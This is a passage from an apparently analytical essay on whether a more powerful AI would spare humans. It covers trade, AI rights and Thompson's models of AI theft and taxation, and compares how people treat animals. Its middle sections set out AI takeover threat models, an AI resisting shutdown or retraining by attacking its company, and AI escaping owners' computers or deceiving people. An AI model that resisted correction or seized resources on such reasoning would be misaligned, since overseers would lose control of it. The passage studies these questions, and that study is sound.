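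Other critics disliked the relationship Hinton had in mind. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs World Labs, told CNN that it was the wrong way to frame the problem and that people should never give up their dignity or agency. A baby can get its mother's attention but doesn't decide where the family lives, and Hinton's plan could similarly keep people alive while leaving every important decision to machines. Emmett Shear, who heads the AI company Softmax, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values. That raises the question of what would keep the AI cooperating once it no longer needed people, which Hinton at least tried to answer.

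### Whether different values make an enemy

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is prejudice. He accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means treating it as an enemy because it is different, and he considers "hate" and "intolerance" fair words for this attitude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this charge in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*.

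In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the reasoning, people worried about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans because they expect the systems to be more likely to murder, steal and create a worthless future. Hanson denies both that AI systems are more likely to murder and steal and that they are more likely to create a worthless future. He expects companies to design AI systems that think and act roughly like people, because the systems will have to fill human roles, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them. He also expects human values to change so much, even without AI, that our descendants may seem alien to us. If he is right about all of this, fearing AI systems more than future humans is only loyalty to one's own group.

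Carlsmith answers that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, it is reasonable to keep Bob away from your children, and tolerance doesn't require you to give him power. Carlsmith accepts that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for murderers, but he thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems that fit into the economy have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson assumes that laws will still protect people when AI systems hold most of the force, which those who hold the values view dispute.

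The charge of simple prejudice against machines doesn't fit its main targets well. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome new minds that surpass humanity one day, as long as those minds didn't kill everyone who stood in the way.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's point about human descendants harder to dismiss. If their values would horrify us even after full reflection, and we care about the future, we seem to have a reason to control what they value. Hanson usually replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't control our values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone, even a person with terrible values, is glad not to have been replaced by someone else. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle might be, if good arguments could persuade him that slavery was wrong, but Hanson doesn't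 think reasoning caused most changes in values. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling future people, and he thinks we should feel the same unease about shaping the values of AI.

A commenter on the essay thought it had missed part of Hanson's case. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because being clever gives them no common cause. AI systems might be just as divided. Another commenter doubted that such division would help people much unless many of those systems were already on their side.

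### Caring about people and sharing their aims

People debating AI often conflate the claim that the strong must care about the weak with the claim that the strong must share the aims of the weak. Soares's example of horses requires only that people care about them, since hardly anyone who keeps a horse shares its aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so fills the future with one perfect day, repeated forever. They consider this outcome implausible and use it only to show that an AI with nearly all our values could still ruin the future. The example depends on the AI deciding how everyone lives. An AI that cared about people running their own lives would not need to value novelty itself, because people could seek it out themselves.

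In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers could in principle aim an AI at whatever people are trying to do, without listing every human value. This would be easier than copying human values exactly, but they think current training methods are far too crude for it. They consider it more important that an AI let people correct it after a mistake. They also describe the reverse problem, in which an AI picks up something like human curiosity and pursues it without much regard for people.

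How far the strong must share the values of the weak depends on what the weak hope to get. To survive on one planet, people may need only an AI that cares about them a little, in the right way. If they want the rest of the universe to be used for things they value, they need an AI that shares many of their aims or lets them decide. In the discussion under his post, Soares wrote that he was mostly concerned with this larger future. Another participant replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

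A strong party could also hold back even if it cared little about the weak and disagreed with most of what they wanted. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes that people design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Such an AI might leave people alone because it doubted its own judgement and preferred to act with the consent of others. But it would have less reason to hold back if it became more confident that it was right.

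## The view that exchange and institutions decide

A shopkeeper who robbed his customers would face the police and lose next week's sales. On the third view, most peace between strong and weak comes about this way, so even a strong party that cares little about the weak may leave them alone.

### An AI that works for wages

Barnett illustrates the view with an AI that wants only paperclips. Somebody hires it, and it spends its wages on paperclips. Both sides gain, although neither cares about what the other wants. He argues that if AI systems could own property and sell their labour, they would have little reason to seize power, and an exceptionally capable system would simply earn more. People would live on the capital they already own and on government benefits, much as comfortable retirees do now.

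A takeover, by contrast, could fail and leave the AI dead or facing punishment. Each ally it recruits might expose the plan, and the fighting would destroy things both sides could have used. Barnett concludes that a well-informed AI would usually do better by compromising.

He gives two reasons why AI systems would leave people's savings alone. First, they would inherit human laws and customs, and robbing the old is unpopular. Second, they need predictable laws to make long-term plans. They too grow old in a sense, because newer systems overtake them, so an AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong rob the obsolete.

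One critic objected that this gives no single AI a reason to behave. One system's actions will hardly affect whether the norm survives, so it could steal from people today and still hope for protection later. Barnett replied that laws against theft deal with a lone thief, but taking the wealth of all humans would require many AI systems to agree and act together. Similarly, if you heard that everyone over 90 was about to lose their savings, you would assume that society had decided on it. A group that makes such a decision sets the rule that will later apply to its own members, so its choice does affect whether they will be protected.

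This answers the objection if no single AI can rob everyone, which Barnett thinks very likely. But AI systems as a group could choose a narrower rule that protects obsolete AI systems and lets all AI systems rob people, just as slaveholders respected each other's property. AI systems might reject that rule because they fear being the next group to lose its property. That fear is strongest when nobody knows where the line will fall next, but the line between humans and machines is unusually clear.

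Barnett also accepts that his scenario may need some cultural assimilation and a disposition to compromise. The AI systems in it don't have to share human goals, but not all values would be compatible with it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful work for us, so she rejects the usual explanation that they have nothing to offer, or nothing we couldn't simply take. She lists 19 kinds of job they could do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, tunnelling under a garden so that we can lay a pipe without digging the garden up, and carrying glue to small cracks. We can't get this work by force, because the most we can take by attacking a colony is some dirt and a few crumbs.

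Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 because they might want more than the minimum they need to survive. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. The colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour. Grace considers this one of the jobs in which ants have the least advantage over people.

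The estimate is rough and omits the cost of keeping a million ants away from the food, but it makes a gain for both sides plausible. Grace thinks the deal doesn't happen because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give in return, and because an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. AI systems will be able to talk to us, so the communication obstacle won't exist between them and people.

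Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. But she argues that AI need not reach that point at the same time as it becomes very powerful, so people may keep some niche uses for a while.

Slavery, which a reader raised against Barnett, is a more serious problem for Grace's argument, since slaveholders could talk and bargain with the people whose labour they took by force. Language makes forced labour possible as well as trade. Grace is right that force can't make an ant clean a floor, but that is because an ant can't understand an order. An overseer could tell people to pick cotton, watch them do it and whip those who fell behind.

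In Grace's simplest example of a bargain with ants, we tell them to leave the house or die. She suggests that we would gain even from this trade. The ants would be better off than if we killed them without warning, but most people would call this a threat, and an AI could make humans the same offer.

Barnett answered the example of slavery by arguing that institutions determine whether the strong trade with the weak or enslave them. The law of the slave states fits this claim well. Courts there generally refused to enforce a contract for an enslaved person, so an owner who promised freedom in return for extra work could take the work and break the promise. But slaveholders and their allies had made that law. Institutions can explain why the strong sometimes treat the weak well only if we can also explain why the strong would set up institutions that protect the weak, or keep them once they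 no longer have to.

### Contracts between people and AI

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms. Barnett expects that without them, some systems would try to escape from their owners' computers. He also argues that an AI that could pursue its goals openly would have less reason to deceive people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, uses game theory to work out which rights would make people safer.

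They consider a moderately powerful AI whose goals conflict with people's. People can't reliably control it, but it can't be sure of defeating them. Under current law, the company that made it owns it. In their example, the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. The company would want to shut it down or retrain it, and would have the legal right to do so. The AI would want to resist, because either step would keep it from reaching its goals. A limited attack would invite retaliation, so each side has reason to disable the other permanently.

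The table gives the payoffs in their model, with the AI's first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein accept that a different order would produce a different game, but they chose this one because it is the hardest to escape.

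Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down works only for some payoffs. People could go on exploiting the AI but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to a fight worth 1,000, and people would prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack brought in 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to keep it obedient, leaving themselves less than 2,999. They would then do better by leaving it alone, and once they did, it would attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would respect the right, since the more generous it was, the more they would gain by violating it.

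Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each end up with 3 if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so without a court both cheat. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, both end up with 2, so each does best by keeping the bargain.

A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on small bargains instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, which it could use for its own goals. An ordinary court could enforce such a deal, and the two sides could make deals like it repeatedly. If each side gains 3 from every deal, each has gained 5,001 after 1,667 deals, which is more than either side would gain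 by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. They write that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only if the parties are very patient. If each side values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, and below that no number of deals is enough. Hardly anyone would be that patient if deals came once a year, but almost everyone would be if thousands came each day. Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of agreements, which helps their case but makes peace depend on how much people and AI trade with each other.

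Contracts don't solve the problem of trust, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, peaceful trade and all-out conflict. Let V be the long-run value of trade and q the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is worth V(1 − q), and attacking is worth 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q). If V is 10,000, trading is the better choice as long as q is below 83%. If V is 6,000, q has to be below 50%, and if V is 5,001, below about 0.1%. Trade that is only slightly better than war would therefore do little to keep the peace between two sides that distrust each other. Salib and Goldstein say that law can also help by giving everyone a common expectation of what the others will do.

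They would also give an AI property rights, so that its owner couldn't confiscate whatever it earned, and the right to sue for damage, so that people couldn't make it "offers" backed by the threat of destroying it. As a warning, they quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which made its victims surrender all their assets and ruined many wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants couldn't collect debts from a trading partner in prison, so they grew reluctant to do business in Portugal at all.

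The example shows that robbing useful people is costly but happens anyway. The Inquisition kept the money, while the whole country bore the losses. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar split with AI, where the company gains from shutting down a misaligned system and everyone else shares the risk that it fights back. But their model treats humans as a single player, so it can't show whether AI companies would accept AI rights that cost them money and make other people safer.

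Salib and Goldstein think rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying or privacy would probably make people less safe, because an AI could use them to gain power quickly or in secret. They take no firm view on political rights, and note that foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in countries where they can't vote. They also expect property rights to make punishment effective, because an AI's savings can be taken away.

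As evidence that trade reduces violence, Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading with each other, which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers decided at random who could trade. But it measured votes rather than violence, and the voters had an army to protect them whatever happened. Neither study involved a side so strong that it could have taken everything at little risk. Salib and Goldstein limit their claim in the same way, since they think law can do little about an AI that could reliably overpower humanity. They also think their scheme fails if people run out of things AI systems want to buy.

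### Thompson's four models

Thompson deals with the AI that Salib and Goldstein leave out. He assumes it gives human welfare zero weight, and in three of his four models it is too strong for people to punish. In each of them it wants zinc that people own, perhaps to make paperclips. The latest version of his paper, from June 2026, removes people's defences one at a time.

The first model is the simple case described earlier, in which people punish theft only when punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft costs them 50 and punishing it costs 30, the AI will buy its zinc rather than steal it. If punishment costs 70, the AI will steal, and people will tolerate it as a town tolerates some shoplifting. The people in Thompson's model face this choice only once. A government that expected many thefts might punish the first at a loss to deter the rest, so the threat of punishment may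 be stronger than it is in the model.

In the second model, the AI is too strong for any government, but equally strong AI systems control other areas. People who lose everything to the local AI can move and take part of their zinc production with them. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AI systems compete for people by taking less from them. A patient AI skims because taking everything now would gain it less than it would lose in later years.

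The exit option lasts only as long as the AI systems don't agree to close it, and strong parties have made such agreements before. Russian landowners competed for peasants until the state took away the peasants' right to leave, and the law code of 1649 let owners recover runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. Thompson accepts that AI systems might collude, and collusion is one way people could end up in his third model.

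In that case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows an idea here from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who expects to stay has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce, because he will take a share of it for years. If he takes everything now, they will have less reason to work and he will get less later.

Let S be what the AI gains in the first year if it steals everything, s what it gains in each later year from people who now produce little, and T what it gains each year if it taxes them instead. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a gain next year is worth δ times the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth

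T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and stealing is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

The AI taxes if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which is the same as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything. The left side is what it would lose next year if it took everything, discounted by its patience. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, then δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for the AI to tax. An AI with a patience of 0.9 values taxing at 400 and stealing at 190, so it taxes. With a patience of 0.5, it values taxing at 80 and stealing at 110, so it steals. The same condition determines whether the AI in the second model skims, with T as the amount it skims.

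The example's numbers are invented, and the next table shows how much depends on them.

| Case | S | T | s | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Taxes bring in more | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Robbed people still produce a lot | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Stealing later brings in as much as taxing | 100 | 40 | 40 | No level is enough |

Thompson expects the AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have suggested building AI systems that care only about the near future as a safety measure, but he warns against this because an impatient AI would have more reason to plunder. Even an AI that could live for a long time may still steal if it expects to be overthrown. Suppose it values next year as much as this one but sees a 40% chance each year that a rival will overthrow it. Its δ is then 0.6,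 and in the starting case it steals. In the second model, rivals protect people by giving them somewhere else to go, but if those rivals can also conquer each other, each AI has a reason to take what it can while it is still in charge.

Thompson adds that the AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate in advance, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. He notes that human rulers have sometimes done this. But kings who made such promises to their parliaments usually needed the money and had subjects who could resist. Nobody could force this AI to keep its promise, so people would have to infer from its interests whether it intended to.

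In the fourth model the AI has a single chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many AI systems each have only weak control over the same people. A tax would be pointless, since the AI won't be there to collect it next year. People can respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to produce it. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

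The AI pays if β ≥ I/E, where β is its patience over the waiting period, I is what it gets by ignoring people and E is its gain from the trade. If I is 24 and E is 30, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people and leaves them poor. With a patient enough AI, people are better off under Thompson's payoffs than under taxation, because the AI pays for what it takes, even though he calls this scenario his bleakest.

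The model leaves out forced labor. The AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been mined, but it could order people to mine it and kill those who refused. Slaveholders did much the same, and they didn't have to pay in advance. Threatening to stop work is useful only against a party that can't, or won't, force people to work.

### Living under a monopolist

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three conditions to hold together:

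1. People cannot credibly punish the AI.
2. They have no exit option.
3. The AI is myopic, meaning that it cares too little about the future.

The last row of the table suggests a fourth. Patience protects people only if the AI would get more each year by taxing them than it could after robbing them. An AI that could run the mines without people would not meet this condition, and the more patient it was, the more it would gain by replacing them.

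Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But people who have nothing the AI wants cannot pay it, however willing they are.

Avoiding the worst outcome may still leave people badly off. In the example, people hand over 40 every year and get nothing back, and Thompson himself writes that "taxing is a kind of theft". They can't leave or vote the AI out, and it would set the tax to bring in the most over time. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, with the AI as a "rational slave-owner" that provides food, healthcare and schooling as long as these raise output. That owner would have no reason to feed people who will never produce anything, such as those with advanced dementia.

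This result depends partly on the AI's values, and a small care weight w makes plunder somewhat less likely. Suppose that stealing harms people by 100 a year and taxing harms them by 40. With w at 0.1, the first year of stealing is worth 100 − 10 = 90 to the AI, each later year of stealing is worth 10 − 10 = 0, and each year of taxing is worth 40 − 4 = 36. The AI now taxes if δ is at least 54/90, or 0.6, compared with 0.67 when w is zero.

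The monopolist must care far more about people's welfare before it will pay them for their zinc. Thompson assumes that an honest purchase earns it less than any kind of theft, so in this example it gains 5 a year from trade while people gain 30. It prefers trading to taxing only if 5 + 30w is greater than 40 − 40w, which requires w to be above 0.5. Self-interest is therefore enough to make a patient AI in this example keep people alive and working, but the AI pays them only if it gives their welfare more than half the weight it gives its own gain.

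## Animals: the same power over them, different treatment

Most farm animals live under something like Thompson's monopolist. A pig can't punish the farmer, move to a kinder one or bargain over its feed, and the same is true of dogs, cows and laboratory mice. Differences in how people treat them must therefore come from the other terms in the choice rule: what people gain by taking (G), what they gain by keeping the animal alive and well (D), and what they value. Laws against cruelty complicate this a little, because someone who beats a dog may be fined, but animals couldn't have forced people to pass those laws.

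### Dogs and pigs

American slaughterhouses kill nearly 130 million pigs a year. Killing a dog for food has been illegal throughout the United States since 2018, except in Native American religious ceremonies. Many pregnant sows live in stalls too narrow to turn around in, and an owner who kept a dog that way for months would risk prosecution. Pigs learn quickly and plainly feel pain, and there is no good reason to think that confinement bothers them less than it bothers dogs.

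Something besides usefulness protects dogs from being eaten. A defender of the third view can say that dogs are worth more alive because they guard houses, herd sheep and keep people company, whereas a pig is useful to its owner mainly as meat. But a stray keeps nobody company. American shelters kill several hundred thousand unwanted dogs a year, and the law forbids anyone to slaughter them for food, although selling the meat could turn an expense into a small income.

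Most Americans find the idea of eating a dog disgusting. That reaction need not come from concern for the dog, since the stray dies whether or not anyone eats it. Disgust can protect an animal without adding to the care weight w. The laws against beating dogs are better evidence of care.

Giving a being less moral weight because of its species alone is called *speciesism*. It may explain part of the difference in how people treat dogs and pigs, but it can't explain why people in France, for example, keep some rabbits as pets, eat others and use others in laboratories. The role people have given a particular animal matters too. It is hard to tell whether people eat pigs because they care little about them or care little about them because they eat them. People do tend to credit the animals they eat with less of a mind.

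### Cattle and buffalo in India

India offers a better comparison, because cattle and water buffalo have much the same uses there: milk, ploughing and meat. Hindus traditionally revere the cow but not the buffalo, and India's constitution directs the government to work towards a ban on killing cows, calves and other milk-producing and draught cattle. Each state makes its own law. The table uses Human Rights Watch's *India National and State Cow Protection Laws* (2019), which describes the laws as of December 2018.

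| State | Maximum penalty for killing cattle | Rule for buffalo |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Life in prison | Slaughter requires a certificate |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 10 years in prison | Fine of up to five times the animal's price |
| Uttar Pradesh | 7 years in prison | Not covered by the cow-slaughter law |
| Chhattisgarh | 7 years in prison | Same as for cattle |
| Kerala | No law listed | No law listed |

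People in Kerala have the same power over a cow as people in Gujarat. A few states also protect buffalo, but where the law treats the two animals differently, it protects cattle more. Uttar Pradesh made its law stricter with a 2020 ordinance that punishes killing a cow with three to ten years in prison (text on the legal website Legitquest).

Meanwhile, India doesn't allow the export of meat from cattle, but it sells buffalo meat all over the world. Buffalo meat exports reached a record $5.1 billion in the financial year 2025–26, according to The Indian Express' *A five-billion dollar, and growing, success story*, which estimates that the trade requires the slaughter of 14 to 15 million buffaloes a year. India had about 110 million buffaloes in 2019.

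Most buffaloes that farmers sell for slaughter are males, or females that no longer give enough milk. A farmer who gets 50,000 rupees for an old buffalo can cover at least a third of the price of a young one, so the meat trade makes dairy farming more profitable. *Buffalo meat exports boom*, an editorial in the same newspaper, argues that India needs a scientific approach to culling unproductive cattle too, and that politicians can't keep avoiding the decision. G is therefore large for both buffaloes and cattle, but in much of India people give up the gain from killing cattle.

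Farmers' dependence on cattle may explain the origin of India's taboo on killing cows, but it fits the present badly. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in the 1960s that the taboo lasted because poor farmers depended on living cattle for ploughing, milk and dung to burn as fuel. But buffaloes supply a large share of India's milk, and tractors have been replacing bullocks for decades. If usefulness were the reason, the laws should have loosened as farmers came to need cattle less. The Wire's *We are always guilty because we are Muslims* recounts that Maharashtra, Haryana, Gujarat and Karnataka all tightened them instead between 2015 and 2021. The Gujarat minister responsible for the change there said the state now put killing a cow on a level with killing a person.

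Values explain this pattern much better than power or profit does, though kindness to cows is only one of the values involved. In 2015 Haryana's chief minister said that Muslims could go on living in India but would have to give up beef, which suggests that some supporters of these laws care more about who eats beef than about the welfare of cows. Human Rights Watch's *Violent Cow-Protection in India* (2019) describes a mob in Jharkhand that in 2016 beat to death two Muslim cattle herders, one of them 12 years old, and hanged their bodies. The laws can save a cow from slaughter once she stops giving milk, but they do little else for her. Many farmers who can't sell such cows turn them loose, and the animals may go hungry. Livestock census figures released in 2020 showed more than five million stray cattle.

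### South Korea's dog-meat law

Comparing one country with itself over time removes many of the differences between countries. Koreans have had the same power over dogs for centuries, but in January 2024 South Korea's parliament voted unanimously to ban breeding, slaughtering or selling dogs for food from 7 February 2027. Ko (2026), in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*, reports that 198 of 1,537 registered farms were still open on 21 September 2026. The number of dogs on farms had fallen from 468,000 in August 2024 to about 7,600.

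Attitudes changed well before the law did. As Koreans grew richer, many began to keep dogs as pets, and more than a quarter of households now have a companion animal. In a survey published shortly before the vote, more than 80% of 2,000 people supported a ban and nearly 95% had eaten no dog meat in the previous year (*In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat*, The Straits Times, 2026). The owner of a dog-stew shop in Seoul said her business had fallen to a third of its former level (*South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’*, Teo, 2026).

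Most voters therefore lost nothing from the ban. Farmers and traders did stand to lose, and the government paid farmers up to 600,000 won (about $424) per dog to close early. The head of the dog farmers' association put the annual profit at about 300,000 won per dog. By that estimate, the highest payment was worth roughly two years' profit and the lowest, 225,000 won, less than one year's. In the rule, G had shrunk to almost nothing for the public, and the state compensated everyone else for part of it.

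Companionship can't fully explain the law, because the dogs on the farms weren't pets. They were mostly large mixed breeds that few Koreans want to adopt. People seem to have extended their feelings about their pets to dogs in general, which is a change in values even if it began with dogs that were useful to them.

That concern had limits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As dog meat ban nears in Korea, canines still require rescue* (2026) reports that about 97% of the roughly 394,000 dogs on the farms that had closed were "shipped out", an official term that covers sale for slaughter or to other dealers. Only 623 were adopted, or about one in 630. The law will keep more dogs from being bred for meat, but it came too late for nearly all those alive when parliament voted. Chickens gained nothing from it, since chicken soup has replaced dog stew as the usual dish on the hottest days of summer. Koreans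 went on eating chickens after they had stopped wanting to eat dogs, though they had just as much power over both.

### Whales

Whaling fleets killed nearly three million large whales in the twentieth century. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates the industry, voted by 25 to 7 to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. By then whalers had killed most of the whales worth hunting, though people often cite the moratorium as a victory for moral concern.

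Whalers killed more than 29,000 blue whales in the Antarctic season of 1930–31 alone. By the early 1970s, probably only a few hundred were left there. Vegetable oils and petroleum products had also replaced whale oil in margarine, soap and lamps. Britain gave up whaling in 1963 and the Netherlands in 1964, several years before the campaign to save the whales became popular, so moral pressure can't have been the main reason. Australia's last whaling station closed in 1978 because it was losing money. An official inquiry later persuaded the government to oppose whaling, partly because whales might be highly intelligent.

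The whaling moratorium looks like a conservation measure. The commission set catch limits at zero while scientists assessed the stocks, and it promised to consider other limits by 1990. Most of the countries that voted for it had no whaling industry to lose.

Later events are better evidence of moral change. Surveys found several hundred thousand minke whales in the Antarctic, and the commission's scientists worked out a cautious method for setting catch limits. The commission kept putting off a decision on the method, and the British chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. The members accepted the method in principle the next year but left the moratorium in place. In 2018 a majority declared that commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Many members had evidently come to think that people shouldn't kill whales for profit, since scarcity can't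 explain why they refused to allow even a small hunt of an abundant species.

Whaling countries were free to reject the moratorium. Norway formally objected to it, resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and still kills several hundred minke whales a year. Japan left the commission in 2019 and hunts in its own waters. Neither country has more power over whales than Australia, and neither earns much from them. National pride and a dislike of foreign interference probably matter more than the meat. So the collapse of stocks and profits ended most whaling, and values then determined which countries gave up the rest. Nobody knows whether the moratorium would survive if whale products became valuable again.

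### What people say and what they buy

People have given up dog meat and whale oil when few still wanted them, but demand for other animals is enormous. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, including over 70 billion chickens and about 1.5 billion pigs, according to figures from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Fish farms kill tens of billions more, with one detailed estimate for 2019 ranging from 78 to 171 billion. Nobody counts farmed fish individually, so researchers divide the total weight by the likely weight of each fish.

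Many people who buy meat say they object to how it is produced. In a 2017 survey of about 1,100 adults in the United States by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 49% supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Researchers at Oklahoma State University, who were sceptical of the result, asked about slaughterhouses again and also got 47%. Yet only about one American in 20 is vegetarian. Some respondents may not have thought about where meat would come from without slaughterhouses, and they could agree with a survey question without changing what they ate.

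Ballot measures are more serious because they make law. In 2008 about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens, pregnant pigs and calves enough room to turn around. In 2016 nearly 80% of Massachusetts voters backed a similar measure that also covered what shops could sell. At the time, only about one in ten American laying hens lived outside a cage. Shoppers in both states could already buy cage-free eggs, but most chose cheaper ones. Agricultural economists call this the vote-buy gap.

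The totals exaggerate the gap somewhat. Voters and shoppers are not the same people, and many eggs go into cakes and restaurant meals whose buyers never see the carton. Values also affect what people buy when something reminds them of the hens. Using supermarket scanner data, the economist Jayson Lusk found in *The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California* (2010) that demand for cage-free eggs in the San Francisco area more than doubled as publicity about the vote grew. But it started low, and most shoppers kept buying ordinary eggs.

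### Why people vote for rules they don't follow

A person could sincerely vote for a cage-free law and still buy ordinary eggs. An American eats roughly as many eggs in a year as one hen lays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching to cage-free eggs costs a shopper $30 a year, and that she would pay $1 a year to free any one hen from its cage. If she switches alone, she pays $30 for something she values at $1, so she buys the ordinary eggs. If a law makes 100 people like her switch together, each pays $30 to free 100 hens, which she values at $100. Given these values, all 100 should vote for the law but keep buying ordinary eggs until it passes.

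This is a collective-action problem with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma in Salib and Goldstein's model. A care weight far too small to change what someone buys can still change how she votes. This explanation depends on her concern growing with the number of hens, but many people will give about the same amount to help 100 animals as to help 10,000. If she would pay at most $20 however many hens the law helped, she should vote against it.

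A less flattering explanation is that people vote for these measures to feel good. One vote almost never decides a ballot, so a voter can support the hens without expecting her own choice to raise the price of eggs. Two other votes help to test this. Egg prices in California rose after Proposition 2 took effect in 2015, yet in 2018 voters approved a stricter measure, Proposition 12, by about the same margin. At least some of them must have known that such laws raise prices. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish factory farming, which would also have applied to imported food. A single vote was very unlikely to decide the result in Switzerland too, so if people voted only to feel good, the Swiss should have approved the ban. Their decision makes more sense if they took the price seriously and cared about farm animals, but not enough to pay more for all their meat,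 milk and eggs.

Proposition 12 bans the sale in California of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less than a minimum amount of space, even if the farm is in another state. Pork producers challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it 5–4 in 2023. In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 224 to 200 for a farm bill that would override it, according to Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* (2026). The pork industry cites a North Dakota State University study that found prices of the covered products rose by nearly 20% in California. Defenders of the law call that exaggerated and point to government data showing that about 27% of producers already comply. By 18 September the Senate's agriculture committee had advanced its own version without the override, though senators could still add it on the floor, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances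 without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026).

The law stands for now, but the pigs' extra space depends on how a few senators vote. The pigs can't influence the result, which is the insecurity that defenders of the power view have in mind. Still, rules have done far more for hens than individual shoppers did. About two in five American laying hens now live outside cages, up from one in ten in 2016, mainly because of state laws and promises by large food companies. Concern for hens did little until people turned it into a rule that applied to everyone, which suggests that values and institutions work better together than either would alone.

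### Power without bargaining

Only human choice stops Indians from treating cows as they treat buffaloes, or Americans from treating dogs as they treat pigs. Power permits the worst treatment, since an animal that could defend itself would not spend its life in a stall. Values largely determine which animals people spare, most easily where people give up little by sparing them. India's cattle laws are the clearest case of people giving up a large gain, but the farmers who pay for old cows are often not the people who demanded the laws.

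Barnett attributed the treatment of animals to their inability to bargain. Neither cows nor buffalo can bargain, so his explanation can't account for the difference in how people treat them. It could still explain why people use nearly all farm animals without their consent. We could test this only if an animal learned to bargain, and none ever has.

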